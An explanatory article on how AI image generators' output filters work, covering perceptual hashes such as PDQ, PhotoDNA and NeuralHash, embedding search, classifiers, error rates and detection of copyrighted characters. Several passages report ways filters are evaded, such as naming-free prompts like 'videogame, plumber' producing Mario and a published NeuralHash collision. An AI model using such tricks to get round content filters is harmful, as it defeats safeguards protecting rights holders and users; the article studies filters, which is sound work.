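# Why Some Concepts Are Easy to Detect in AI-Generated Images and Others Hard

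## How output filters work and how their errors are counted

An image generator is a program that turns a written request, sometimes together with an uploaded picture, into a new image. Companies that offer generators to the public forbid certain results, such as sexual pictures of real people, and the large services use an output filter to check each image automatically before the user receives it. The filter's target is whatever the company wants it to catch, such as a single photograph, a cartoon character, a painter's style, a place or a kind of harm. Filters catch some targets almost every time and do much worse on others.

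### From request to release

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes three checks that apply when someone asks ChatGPT for a picture. First, a language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies and refuses it if it finds a violation. If the request passes, a second model checks it again, along with any picture the user has uploaded. This model handles both images and text, and OpenAI trained it to reason about content policies. Then the generator makes the image, the second model checks the result, and the service shows it or blocks it.

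Other generators follow a similar sequence. Google Cloud lists separate codes for filters on the prompt and filters on the output image. If a customer's settings forbid faces, it checks for them only in the finished image. It checks for personal information, such as card numbers, only in the prompt. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the output check for video covers the frames, a transcript of the audio and a written description of the scene.

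Only the output check examines the finished image, so only it can catch something the request did not mention. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) measures how much this adds. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts it had written to provoke violations, and an automatic grader judged that 685 broke the rules. The prompt check would have stopped 529 of these. The output check caught 129 of the remaining 156, leaving 27 that would reach the user.

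### Four kinds of detector

The simplest method is to match images against stored codes. The company computes a short code from every image it wants to block and keeps the codes in a list. When the generator produces a new image, the service computes its code in the same way and looks for a match. Services use perceptual hashes, which change little when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, because an ordinary file checksum changes completely if even one pixel changes. The method needs no information about what an image shows, but the company must already have a copy of any image it wants to catch.

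Comparing embeddings is a looser method. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network assigns to an image so that similar images get similar lists. The company stores the embeddings of some example images, its reference set, and measures how close each new output lies to them. A common measure for two lists a and b is cosine similarity, (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), which equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls towards 0 when they have little in common. *MONET* (2026) used embeddings to audit the clean-up of its collection of about 119 million images for training generators. It searched the 100 nearest neighbours of a few known sexual images and found nothing harmful that its other filters had missed. The weakness of this method is that the network's training determines which images count as close. Two images can lie close together because they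 share an object, a palette or a layout, and the distance alone does not show which.

A trained classifier doesn't need stored examples when it checks an image. Its makers collect images that people have labelled as containing the target or not, then adjust a neural network until it gives high scores to images with the target and low scores to the rest. The resulting classifier is fast but narrow. In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) timed eight freely available classifiers, most of which took between 0.03 and 0.12 seconds per image. NudeNet, a nudity detector, correctly classified 44% of a set of sexual images but none of the images of weapons, cigarettes or violence. A weapon detector correctly classified 74% of the weapon images and none of the sexual images. The classifiers scored zero on these other harms mainly because they had no labels for them. Adding a new target requires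 new labelled images and more training.

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers questions about them in words, so the company can write its policy in plain language and ask the model whether an image violates it. To change what the filter looks for, the company edits the policy text. These models used to be slow. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the older model GPT-4o needed about five seconds per image, though their own smaller model needed 0.3 seconds. Detailed instructions help. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave several models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky at different levels of detail. When they added the specific rules and exceptions for each label, the models flagged roughly half as many posts and came closer to the human decisions.

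Following a written policy is still harder than recognising what is in the picture. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) built 2,000 test cases from only 265 images, and nearly all of the images pass under one policy and fail under another. For example, a nude in a medical setting may pass under rules for medical education but must fail under rules for a family service. People answered 89% of the cases correctly. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored 74%, and Llama Guard 4, a model Meta built for safety filtering, scored 51%, about what guessing would give. In the *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) tests, models similarly picked out part of the relevant evidence but often failed to combine it into the decision the rules required.

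Since each kind of detector misses different things, a company can run several and block an image if any one of them flags it. *MONET* did this with three classifiers, accepting some false alarms in return for fewer misses. Combining detectors can reject many more images than using one. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of how training data leads to unsafe output, ran four detectors over the same 7.94 million images. LlavaGuard flagged 1.2% of them, ShieldGemma 1.7%, Stable Diffusion's safety checker 2.4% and Llama Guard 3 12.8%. Requiring an image to pass all four would have removed 14.7% of the images that LlavaGuard accepted. We can't tell from these rates whether Llama Guard 3 found harms that the other three missed or flagged many harmless images.

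### Counting the errors

Most detectors produce a score, and the company picks the threshold above which the filter acts. In the spam example from Google's developer lesson *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, an email with a score of 0.51 goes to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5 and to the inbox if the threshold is 0.95. A higher threshold brings fewer false alarms but more misses.

For any one threshold there are four possible outcomes. The filter can flag a true target (a true positive, TP) or miss it (a false negative, FN), and it can flag a harmless image (a false positive, FP) or let it pass (a true negative, TN). Google defines three ratios from these counts:

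- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of true targets that the filter flags.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless images that the filter flags by mistake.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged images that really contain the target.

Suppose a service generates a million images, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, contain the target. Its filter has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. The filter blocks 950 of the 1,000 images that contain the target, along with 1% of the 999,000 harmless images, or 9,990. Of the 10,940 blocked images, 950 contain the target, so precision is about 9%.

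The trouble comes from the base rate, the share of all images that contain the target. If p is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p)).

If one image in ten contained the target, the same filter would have a precision of 91%. If only one in a thousand did, the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.1% for even half of the flags to be correct. Overall accuracy does not reflect this problem, because at that base rate a filter that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9% of the images.

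Recall alone can also mislead, because a filter that blocks every image has a recall of 100%. OpenAI reported that its image check for Images 2.0 caught 598 of 685 violating images, a recall of 87.3%, but gave no false positive rate, so outsiders cannot tell how many ordinary pictures the check blocks. For Sora 2, OpenAI published both rates. The filter stopped 99.7% of the self-harm videos in the test and wrongly blocked 5.4% of the harmless ones. For extremism and hate, the figures were 96.8% and 0.9%. Of the six categories, self-harm had both the highest recall and the highest false positive rate, as a lower threshold would produce.

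A detector that is good at telling harmful images from harmless ones can also miss most of the harmful ones if its threshold is too high. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) ran three moderation tools on 1,500 generated images that people had labelled, all with a threshold of 0.5. On self-harm, OpenAI's Moderation API had a precision of 93% and a recall of only 15%, while Amazon's Rekognition had a precision of 18% and a recall of 65%. OpenAI's tool nearly always gave self-harm images higher scores than the rest, so a lower threshold would have caught many of the images it missed.

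The false positive rate also depends on which harmless examples go into the test. Majumdar and colleagues ran the same model, Gemini 3.5, with the same policy on four sets of 1,000 Bluesky posts. The posts contained text and often images, and few would resemble an image generator's output, but the same arithmetic applies to generated images. The last column is calculated from their figures for precision and recall.

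| Set of posts | Harmful, by human label | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From verified organisations | 0% | – | – | 0% |
| Random | 2.7% | 67% | 55% | about 1.5% |
| Unflagged, but similar to flagged posts | 34.6% | 87% | 80% | about 12% |
| Already flagged by Bluesky | 83.7% | 97% | 88% | about 68% |

Precision rises from the top of the table to the bottom, but the false positive rate gets far worse. The last set had only 163 harmless posts, so there were few to flag by mistake, and Bluesky's own system had already misclassified them. On the random posts, that system had a precision of 100% and a recall of 12%. The 5.4% for Sora 2 calls for the same caution, because OpenAI drew its test from prompts by testers who were trying to get past the safeguards. Everyday requests would probably trigger fewer false alarms.

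### Failing to see and failing to define

Some targets are much harder for a filter to detect than others that seem similar. A filter can learn to detect a famous cartoon character much more easily than a painter's style, although both are the recognisable work of particular artists. It can match a known photograph but has difficulty identifying the location in a picture of a street in an unnamed town, even when both show the same street.

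A detector can score poorly on such a target for either of two reasons. It may misclassify images that people agree on, in which case better training data, a larger reference set or a stronger model might help. Or people may disagree about what counts as the target. Some of them will then consider the detector's output wrong, whatever it is, and better engineering won't remove the disagreement. Both problems can lower measured recall, because calculating recall assumes that the true cases are known.

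Researchers look for the second cause by giving the same images to several people and measuring annotator agreement, usually on a scale where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than would be expected by chance. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people sorted 400 generated images into safe and unsafe, and their agreement was 0.79. An overall figure like this can hide differences between types of harm. Giakoumoglou and colleagues had eight people rate images for each harm separately, and agreement was 0.85 for both sexual content and violence, 0.80 for self-harm, 0.62 for stereotypes and 0.61 for hate speech. They disagreed, for example, about a picture of a rally with British flags. All eight raters had a Greek cultural background, so a more mixed group might well have agreed less.

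Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited such a group of 637 people, spread evenly over 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, to rate 1,000 generated images along with their prompts. Agreement among them was 0.24. This understates agreement on ordinary output, because the researchers favoured images that had split earlier raters and asked for degrees of harm on a five-point scale. The disagreement partly followed ethnicity. In simulated panels of five, South Asian, Latino and Black raters each flagged between 24 and 28 images as biased that everyone else tended to pass. Automatic detectors also disagreed with each other and with trained raters. LlavaGuard flagged 34% of the images as unsafe, ShieldGemma 25% and a panel of trained raters 24%, but all three flagged only 9%.

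A company can settle what counts as a violation for its own purposes by writing a policy and training its raters to apply it. Recall is then once again well defined as the share of images breaking the company's rule that the filter catches. Users who would draw the line elsewhere will still report errors that the company doesn't count.

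## Copies of known images

Copies of images already on file are the easiest to detect. People seldom disagree about whether two files show the same image, so nearly all the errors come from the detector. An output filter can use a list of known images when a user uploads one and the generator returns it with few changes, or when the generator reproduces one from its training data.

The filter needs only the codes of the listed pictures, not the pictures themselves. This matters most for images of child sexual abuse, which companies generally may not keep. Apple (2021) explained that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the only non-governmental organisation in the United States that may legally hold them, so companies rely on it for the codes.

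*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) sorts perceptual hashes into those that divide an image into squares, those that transform it into waves, and those that use machine learning. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, at least in its first version, measured the shading of squares. Meta's PDQ uses waves, and Apple's NeuralHash uses a neural network. PDQ is the easiest of these to explain because Meta published it in full.

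### How PDQ compares two images

Meta, then called Facebook, released PDQ as free software in 2019. According to Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), the design owes much to an older hash called pHash. Cole (2026), in *Similarity at scale*, sets out the steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Shrink the image to at most 512 × 512 pixels and drop the colour, keeping only the brightness.
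2. Blur the result and reduce it to a grid of 64 × 64 values.
3. Rewrite the grid as a sum of wave patterns, from broad bands of light and dark down to fine ripples. This step is a discrete cosine transform. PDQ keeps the strengths of 256 coarse patterns, arranged 16 × 16, and ignores the fine detail.
4. Find the median of the 256 strengths. Write 1 for each strength above the median and 0 for each of the others.

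The resulting code is 256 bits, or 32 bytes, long. The program compares two images by counting the positions at which their codes differ, a number called the Hamming distance. In Cole's example, compressing a picture to a fifth of its file size changed 2 bits, shrinking it changed 10, adding noise changed 14 and trimming it by 10 pixels changed 18. The code of a different picture differed by 120 bits.

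To see whether 18 is a small distance, suppose that a fair coin decided every bit of both codes. Each position would then differ with probability ½, so the distance would have

mean = 256 × ½ = 128 and standard deviation = √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8.

PDQ's documentation, as quoted on pkg.go.dev, recommends treating two codes as a match if their distance is 31 bits or less. That is 97 bits, or about 12 standard deviations, below the mean for random codes, so two of them would match about once in 10³⁷ comparisons.

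*PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) gives the limit as 30, which makes almost no difference. PDQ splits the strengths at their median, so a normal code has 128 ones and 128 zeros, and two such codes always differ in an even number of places. Codes without this even split come mostly from poor images, such as tiny thumbnails. PDQ also gives each image a quality score based on its visible features, and the documentation recommends discarding the codes of images that score 49 or less.

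Some real photographs have hashes much closer together than the coin model predicts. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) compared about 50 million random pairs from a million Flickr photos. The average distance was 128 bits and the standard deviation 8.2, almost exactly as the model predicts. But the model fails for the closest pairs, which are the ones that cause false matches. In another 12.5 million pairs, of compressed photos, the closest two differed in 64 bits. Random codes would come that close about once in 4 × 10¹⁵ comparisons. Among the original photos, the closest pair differed in 10 bits, well inside the recommended limit. Those two may have been versions of one picture, since the researchers had removed only files that were identical byte for byte.

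The bits depend on each other because photographs share layouts. Many portraits, for example, show a head and shoulders against a plain background, so their broad patterns of light and dark tend to match. When McKeown and Buchanan put the same black border around unrelated photos, the average distance between them fell from 128 bits to 123. Shared layouts are a bigger problem for pHash, which has shorter codes. While removing duplicates from its image collection, *MONET* found groups of unrelated pictures whose pHash codes differed by a single bit. Some were patterns of horizontal stripes, and others showed a small object, such as a bee, a motocross rider or a coffee mug, on a plain background.

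These rare close pairs matter because the lists are long. Facebook's *Goals and non-goals* sets design targets for Meta's matching software that include a list of at least 10 million PDQ codes on one machine and 100 million on several. Checking a million generated images against 10 million codes takes 10 trillion comparisons. If the codes were random, we would expect no accidental matches. The coin model can't predict the rate of accidental matches for real images, so the company has to measure it.

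Recall depends on how the copy was altered. Dalins and colleagues tested PDQ on 225,887 images from ten Australian police investigations of child abuse. When they converted the images to other file formats, 99.96% stayed within 30 bits of the original. Adding small text also had little effect. But PDQ missed just over half of the copies with an opaque logo a quarter the size of the picture's shorter side. McKeown and Buchanan used a smaller watermark, usually a tenth of the picture's height, and it changed 26 bits on average.

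Cropping interferes more with matching because each wave pattern spans the whole picture, so moving the frame changes many of the strengths at once. People can also deliberately alter a picture to avoid a match, and researchers have done so against several widely used hashes.

### PhotoDNA and NeuralHash

Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find known images of child sexual abuse. More than 150 organisations use it, but Microsoft has never published the exact algorithm, so outsiders have had to test it with leaked code.

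The best-known figure for PhotoDNA's accuracy, one false match in 50 billion, first appeared as a requirement. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel) reports that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid agreed in 2008 that a detector should take under two milliseconds per image, wrongly flag at most one image in 50 billion and correctly flag at least 99%. In a 2021 interview on the SafeToNet Foundation's podcast *Digital Crime Scenes*, Farid agreed that such terms were "set up to fail" and said they addressed the wrong problem. PhotoDNA addresses a narrower one, finding more copies of pictures that someone has already identified.

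Farid gave PhotoDNA's expected error rate as one in 50 billion, and the European Commission repeated this figure in 2023. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the Commission's figure to a 2019 report by Farid that does not explain how he arrived at it. In *PhotoDNA*, the International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children puts the rate at one in 10 billion. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* mentions an NCMEC study with a rate below one in a trillion, but advises caution because the details are missing.

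Apple published more about NeuralHash, which it announced in August 2021 to find known abuse images among the photos that customers upload to iCloud. A neural network extracts features from each photo, and a further step reduces them to 96 bits, which the phone compares with an encrypted list. Apple checked 100 million harmless photographs against NCMEC's codes and got three false matches. A separate set of about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults produced none.

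Apple assumed a much worse rate for its safety calculation, one false match per million photos, and planned to act only when an account had about 30 matches. It wanted the chance of wrongly flagging any given account to stay below one in a trillion. If false matches occurred independently at the assumed rate, an account would need nearly six million photos before its chance of collecting 30 reached one in a trillion. The independence assumption is weak, however, because a person's photos resemble each other. A library with hundreds of similar portraits could collect several false matches for the same reason. Apple's employees would also have looked at a reduced copy of each matching photo before reporting anyone.

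Within weeks, a programmer, Asuhariet Ygvar, published code for extracting NeuralHash from Apple's software, and Cory Cornelius used it to construct two different images with the same hash. The security blog Educated Guesswork said this was unsurprising and changed little. It quoted Apple's response that its servers would check every matching picture with a second, independent hash before a person saw it. A wrong match on NeuralHash would then usually fail the second check.

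Neal Krawetz, who works on image forensics, rejected the one-in-a-trillion figure. He complained in OSNews' *one bad apple* that Apple had not published enough for others to confirm how the system worked. Apple withdrew the plan after wider objections to scanning people's devices, though NeuralHash remains installed on them.

In 2026 Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested both hashes on 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. The collection contained at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates that a good hash should match. Microsoft has not disclosed its distance thresholds for PhotoDNA, so they used two that earlier researchers had recommended. The last column is calculated from their counts and the collection's total of about 20.5 billion possible pairs.

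| Hash and threshold | Duplicates missed | False matches | False matches per pair compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, identical codes only | 64.7% | 12 | 1 in 1.7 billion |
| PhotoDNA, distance 150 | 24.1% | 1 | 1 in 20 billion |
| PhotoDNA, distance 175 | 17.8% | 32 | 1 in 640 million |

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel concluded that both hashes fail the 2008 requirements, and that they miss the false-alarm requirement by many orders of magnitude. The size of that gap depends on how the rate is calculated. They divided the number of images with a false match by the number of images, whereas the last column divides by the number of comparisons. Calculated per comparison, PhotoDNA's rate at the stricter threshold is fairly near one in 50 billion, but this is based on a single false match, which is too few to estimate a rate reliably.

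A service compares each image with every code on its list, so its false-match rate per image is much higher than the rate per comparison. If all the images were portraits, one false match in 20 billion comparisons would mean that a service with a list of 10 million codes wrongly matched about one image in 2,000. Most services handle more varied pictures and would have fewer false matches. Neither hash produced a false match on the same number of photographs without people.

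The hashes are probably better at finding true copies than the missed duplicates suggest. Some of the pairs were separate photographs of the same person in nearly the same pose, and the NeuralHash test accepted only identical codes, although Apple's design also allowed for close ones. Still, PhotoDNA's recall of 76% or 82% is far below the required 99%.

The tests also show why NeuralHash has trouble telling faces apart. On photographs without people, each of its 96 bits was 1 about half the time, and almost no pairs of bits were noticeably related. On faces, 30 of the bits had one value much more often than the other, and 14% of the pairs agreed or disagreed too often to be independent. The first accidental match came after about 70,000 face photographs, compared with the roughly 280 trillion images expected for random 96-bit codes. The researchers estimate that NeuralHash separates faces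 only as well as a random code of about 31 bits. Apple reproduced all their results on NeuralHash and told them it was looking for solutions.

A better-trained network can recognise images after more editing. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) compared NeuralHash with a newer learned hash, DinoHash, on a million AI-generated pictures, and DinoHash recognised edited copies significantly more often. The false positive rate was too small to measure, so the researchers estimated it with a formula. Given the results on faces, such estimates need to be checked on images that share a layout.

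### Copied training images

Hashing finds only copies of stored files, and a newly generated image has no stored original. If a company bans one photograph of a politician and the generator makes a new picture of the same person, the hashes of the two pictures will usually differ about as much as those of unrelated images. Hashing also won't detect a cartoon character that the generator redraws in a new pose.

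Generators sometimes reproduce all or part of their training images. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) looked for such cases. They counted a generated image as a copy if an object in its foreground or background also appeared in a training image, identical apart from small changes such as flips and slight colour shifts. They excluded similarity of style, which they considered highly subjective.

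Under this definition a filter has to find copied parts. The usual comparison of embeddings is poorly suited to that, because a single list of numbers describes the whole image. Somepalli and colleagues give the example of a generated picture with a car copied from one photograph and a tree copied from another. A good detector should place the picture close to both photographs. But ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality:

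d(car photo, tree photo) ≤ d(car photo, output) + d(output, tree photo).

If the output were at distance 0.1 from each source photograph, the photographs could be at most 0.2 apart, even though they are unrelated. A network that places unrelated photographs far apart must therefore place the output far from at least one of its sources, and the search will miss that copy.

To get around this, the researchers cut each embedding into chunks. In the type of network they used, a vision transformer, each chunk describes mainly one small patch of the image. They compared the corresponding chunks of two images and kept only the highest score:

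similarity(a, b) = max over i of (aᵢ · bᵢ),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the i-th chunks. One chunk can now match the car photograph and another the tree photograph, without making the two photographs similar to each other. A strong match in one place also no longer disappears in the average of everything else.

They tested ten networks, mostly by comparing whole images, on searches where they knew the right answers. The scores below, for four of the networks, run from 0 to 100 and are higher when the right images appear nearer the top of the search results. For the first two tests, the researchers pasted part of one picture into another. In the other two, the networks had to find different photographs of the same building or the same species of bird.

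| Network | Pasted square | Pasted object or background | Same building in Paris | Same bird species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSCD, trained to find altered copies | 89.8 | 67.0 | 45.8 | 2.0 |
| DINO, compared chunk by chunk | 93.5 | 46.4 | 45.4 | 5.8 |
| Swin, trained to name objects | 74.8 | 24.5 | 72.1 | 15.5 |
| CLIP, trained on pictures and captions | 59.5 | 20.4 | 68.9 | 8.6 |

Of the ten networks, SSCD scored best on pasted objects and worst on bird species, where Swin scored best. Training a network to find copies evidently makes it treat two photographs of the same kind of bird as different, which is correct when looking for copies but useless for recognising a concept. It is less clear whether comparing chunks helps. DINO did well with this method, but the table does not include DINO with whole-image comparison. SSCD, which uses a single list for each image, was better at finding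 irregularly shaped objects. The researchers reported that the two methods often returned different matches and that both could be suitable.

Scanned documents raise a similar problem. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scans, found perceptual hashing unsuitable for two kinds of duplicate. Two scans of the same page often get different codes because of scanner noise and distortion. Copies of a form with different entries also get different codes, because a hash is supposed to respond to such differences. The auditors used a search that took little compute to propose likely pairs, then matched small distinctive points between the images in each pair.

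*MONET* also used two passes, first pHash and then SSCD embeddings to catch larger crops, colour changes and added watermarks. An output filter could do the same, but storing an embedding for every patch of every reference image would take far more space than PDQ's 32 bytes per image.

How much copying a search finds depends on the generator. Somepalli and colleagues trained small generators on photographs of celebrities. With 300 training images, most outputs were extremely similar to a training image. With 3,000, only a few outputs were plain copies. With the full set of about 30,000, even the closest outputs differed from the training images. A larger generator trained on the ImageNet collection showed no significant copying either.

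Stable Diffusion 1.4, a public generator from 2022 with a far larger training set, copied material from its training images. The researchers prompted it with 9,000 captions from its training data and compared the generated images with 12 million training images. About 170 outputs, or 1.88%, had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 with some training image, and many of these contained copied material. No output matched the image whose caption was its prompt.

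Some outputs copied only part of a training image. When a prompt contained the words "Canvas Wall Art Print", about a fifth of the outputs included the same sofa from the training data, whatever picture the prompt asked for on the wall. Repetition in the training set probably contributed, since the training images that outputs closely matched appeared 34 times on average, compared with about 12 for a random training image.

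The 1.88% figure applies to Stable Diffusion 1.4, not to today's generators, and it depends on the prompts and the reference set. Training captions may lead to more copying than other prompts because some contain phrases closely tied to one picture. But the search covered less than 0.6% of the training data, so it could have missed copies. For example, the generator also reproduced Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, which was in its training data but outside the part the researchers searched. A company that trains its own generator could search all the training data, but this would take much more computation.

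Even with a complete reference set, someone has to decide how similar an image must be to count as a copy. Somepalli and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for known paintings by about 20 artists, and the results ranged from recognisable reproductions to new pictures in the artist's style. They also shortened a prompt for Hokusai's *Great Wave off Kanagawa* until little more than "painting" and "wave" remained, and the outputs still had a wave shaped like Hokusai's. Similarity scores are not enough to settle such cases, because pictures of some subjects vary little. In the ImageNet test, generated images of bananas, peacocks and theatre curtains were the most similar to training images, but the researchers found no exact copies among them.

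## Copyrighted characters

Hashing can't match a known character that a generator redraws from scratch, but people can easily identify one. If a generator paints Mario, the plumber from Nintendo's video games, in oils and asleep on a train, almost anyone who has played the games will recognise him. Vision-language models usually will too. Their main error with famous characters is mistaking someone else for the character and flagging the picture.

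A character stays recognisable when redrawn because its owner keeps a small set of features fixed. Many artists draw Mario for games, films and toys, and audiences have to recognise him every time. Each feature also takes up only a small part of the picture, so a new pose or background can move it without destroying it. A switch from cartoon to oil paint changes the texture of his red cap but not its colour. Few other figures have features that are both fixed and confined to a small area.

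Detectors also have plenty of training data, because the web holds thousands of pictures of any famous character with the name in the caption, drawn by different people in different poses. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang et al., 2024) points out that methods designed for near-exact copies fail on this variety, because a character is more like a general concept than a single picture. The variety helps a network that learns from captioned images, because it separates the features that stay the same from those that change.

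### Taking Mario apart

Mario usually has:

- a red cap with an M on a white disc
- a thick dark moustache under a large round nose
- blue overalls with yellow buttons over a red shirt
- white gloves
- a short, stout build

Apart from the badge, each of these is ordinary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one cartoon man in 20 wears a red cap, one in five has a thick moustache, one in 20 wears blue overalls and one in ten wears white gloves. If the features occurred independently, the share of cartoon men with all four would be

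1/20 × 1/5 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1/20,000.

Cartoon workmen often wear caps and overalls together, so these features aren't fully independent and the true share would be higher. But the calculation shows how a few common features can pick out one character.

Mario becomes harder to recognize as these features are removed one at a time. Without the M, nearly everyone will still see Mario. If the gloves are removed too, the remaining combination fits one cartoon man in 2,000, and most people will still recognize him. If a grey suit then replaces the overalls, the combination fits one in 100. Some viewers will see Mario in a suit, and others will see a man with a moustache and a red cap. Without the moustache, only the cap is left, and that isn't enough to identify him.

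The picture will remind people of Mario for much longer if the M badge is the last feature to change, because hardly anything else has that badge. Some changes can also turn him into a different character. If the cap and shirt turn green, the M becomes an L and the figure grows taller, the picture shows Mario's brother Luigi, whom Nintendo also owns.

No single feature is necessary, then, and viewers will stop seeing Mario at different points in the sequence. A detector that misses him at the start is clearly wrong, but around the grey suit people disagree about the right answer.

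Luxi He and colleagues ran something close to this experiment on image generators. They asked Playground v2.5 for 50 characters by name, and an automatic detector found about 30 of them in the results. Then they had a language model rewrite each request to avoid the name and describe a different character, as OpenAI's DALL·E 3 did at the time. The detector still found about 14, because a rewritten request could omit the name but keep the character's features. The one for Mario described a robust man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls.

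The number fell to about four when the researchers also gave the generator a negative prompt, a list of things to keep out of the picture, containing the character's name and ten words closely associated with it. The pictures still showed the right general type, such as a cartoon mouse, but usually without the character's distinctive features. On an automatic measure of whether the general type was right, they scored slightly higher than pictures made from names alone (0.81 against 0.75).

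### CopyCat and the generic prompt

That work set the method for most later studies. Its test, CopyCat, covers 50 popular characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Batman, Elsa, Pikachu and Doraemon. It measures whether a viewer would recognise an existing copyrighted character in an image, not whether the image infringes copyright, which courts settle case by case.

The researchers used GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, as the detector. They asked it whether each image showed a copyrighted character and, if so, which one. To check its answers, six of the researchers independently labelled 200 generated images of 20 characters. GPT-4V matched the majority label on 82.5% of them. Its agreement score with the majority was 0.65, while most pairs of researchers scored between 0.6 and 0.8 with each other. On 50 further characters, including Shrek and Bugs Bunny, its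 accuracy was 80% and its agreement score 0.52. All the labellers had worked on the study, and outsiders might have labelled some images differently.

When the question named the character to look for, GPT-4V's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 69%, and from 80% to 58% on the further characters. Two other models also did worse. This is a problem for a company building such a filter, because the obvious method is to take a list of protected characters and ask about each in turn. Naming a character may make a model more likely to accept a partial resemblance, though He and colleagues did not establish the cause.

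The best-known finding in "Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them" is that the words "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario. Descriptions of about 60 words, without names, produced about 24 of the 50 characters in the image generator Playground, and five keywords did almost as well. The most effective keywords were those that appeared most often beside the character's name in LAION, a public collection of web images and captions. Misspelt names worked much worse, producing only eight characters with one wrong letter and only one character with three wrong letters.

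Checking the prompt can catch some requests for copyrighted characters. He et al. gave a language model 200 descriptions of such characters and 200 ordinary prompts. The model recognised 94% of the descriptions and wrongly flagged 3% of the ordinary prompts. But those were full descriptions, and a request for just "a video game plumber" doesn't look like a request for a copyrighted character.

Services still seem to rely heavily on names to decide what to block. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas et al., 2026) tested 14 image generators in March 2026 with 1,809 prompts about 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. Some prompts named the subject and others only described it. The three strictest services, two from Amazon and one from Runway, refused about 80% of the prompts that contained a name, or nearly all of them when logos are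 excluded. They refused descriptions much less often. The error codes did not show whether a service had rejected the prompt or the finished image.

Leaving out Wonder Woman's name makes little difference to whether a generator produces a recognisable character. Hoag and colleagues give the example of 56 requests for her, half of which included her name. The services refused 15, and an automatic detector found a recognisable character in 40 of the 41 images they returned, even though one of the descriptions wrongly gave her golden hair. For the actor Daniel Craig, the services refused only seven requests, but the detector recognised someone in just 19 of the other 49 images. Wonder Woman's tiara, lasso and red and blue costume are easy to describe, whereas the description of Craig, which included short dark hair, blue eyes and a strong jaw, fits many men. Companies may also have trained their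 generators to avoid celebrities' faces, which would lower the detection rate.

### Innocent lookalikes

Qipan Xu, Zhenting Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?*, built a test that included deliberate lookalikes, because a test with only real characters can't reveal false alarms. They collected 200 generated images for each of five characters. Some showed the character, and others were made by giving the generator a description of the character with its name as a negative prompt. This produced, for example, a masked vigilante in a dark cape who resembled Batman but wasn't him. Ten people who knew the characters voted on the 50 most doubtful images.

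Seven vision-language models then judged the pictures, either without examples or after seeing a few labelled ones. Nearly all of them identified almost every real character but also flagged many lookalikes. The table gives precision and recall for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 without examples and for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with examples, which the researchers considered the best performer. The last column is calculated.

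| Character | Reported ratio of real characters | Claude 3.5: precision / recall | GPT-4o mini: precision / recall | GPT-4o mini: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-Man | 0.41 | 42% / 100% | 58% / 100% | 50% or 30% |
| Batman | 0.51 | 51% / 100% | 54% / 97% | 86% or 42% |
| Iron Man | 0.44 | 43% / 100% | 52% / 93% | 67% or 38% |
| Superman | 0.53 | 55% / 100% | 67% / 100% | 56% or 26% |
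| Super Mario | 0.64 | 64% / 100% | 82% / 93% | 36% or 13% |

The last column has two values because the reported ratio is ambiguous. It could be the share of all 200 images that show the real character, which gives the higher value, or the number of images of the real character divided by the number of lookalikes, which gives the lower. The higher values are more likely given Claude's results. A filter that flags every image has a precision equal to the share of images that show the real character, and Claude's precision is within two percentage points of the reported ratio for all five characters, so it probably flagged nearly every image. Even if the lower values are correct, Claude flagged between 36% and 58% of the lookalikes.

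GPT-4o mini raised the fewest false alarms on Mario and the most on Batman. This is probably because Mario's features seldom occur together elsewhere, whereas many other comic-book vigilantes also wear capes and masks and appear in cities at night.

To find out why GPT-4o mini had wrongly flagged some lookalikes, Qipan Xu and colleagues asked it for a plausible reason to call each image a violation. Its answers cited a cape, mask and dark colours for Batman; a hat, moustache, overalls and gloves for Mario; and an acrobatic pose for Spider-Man. These answers are weak evidence, because a model can produce a plausible reason for almost any picture. The researchers also cut the figures out of their backgrounds before giving them to a model. This made little difference, so the backgrounds probably didn't cause the errors.

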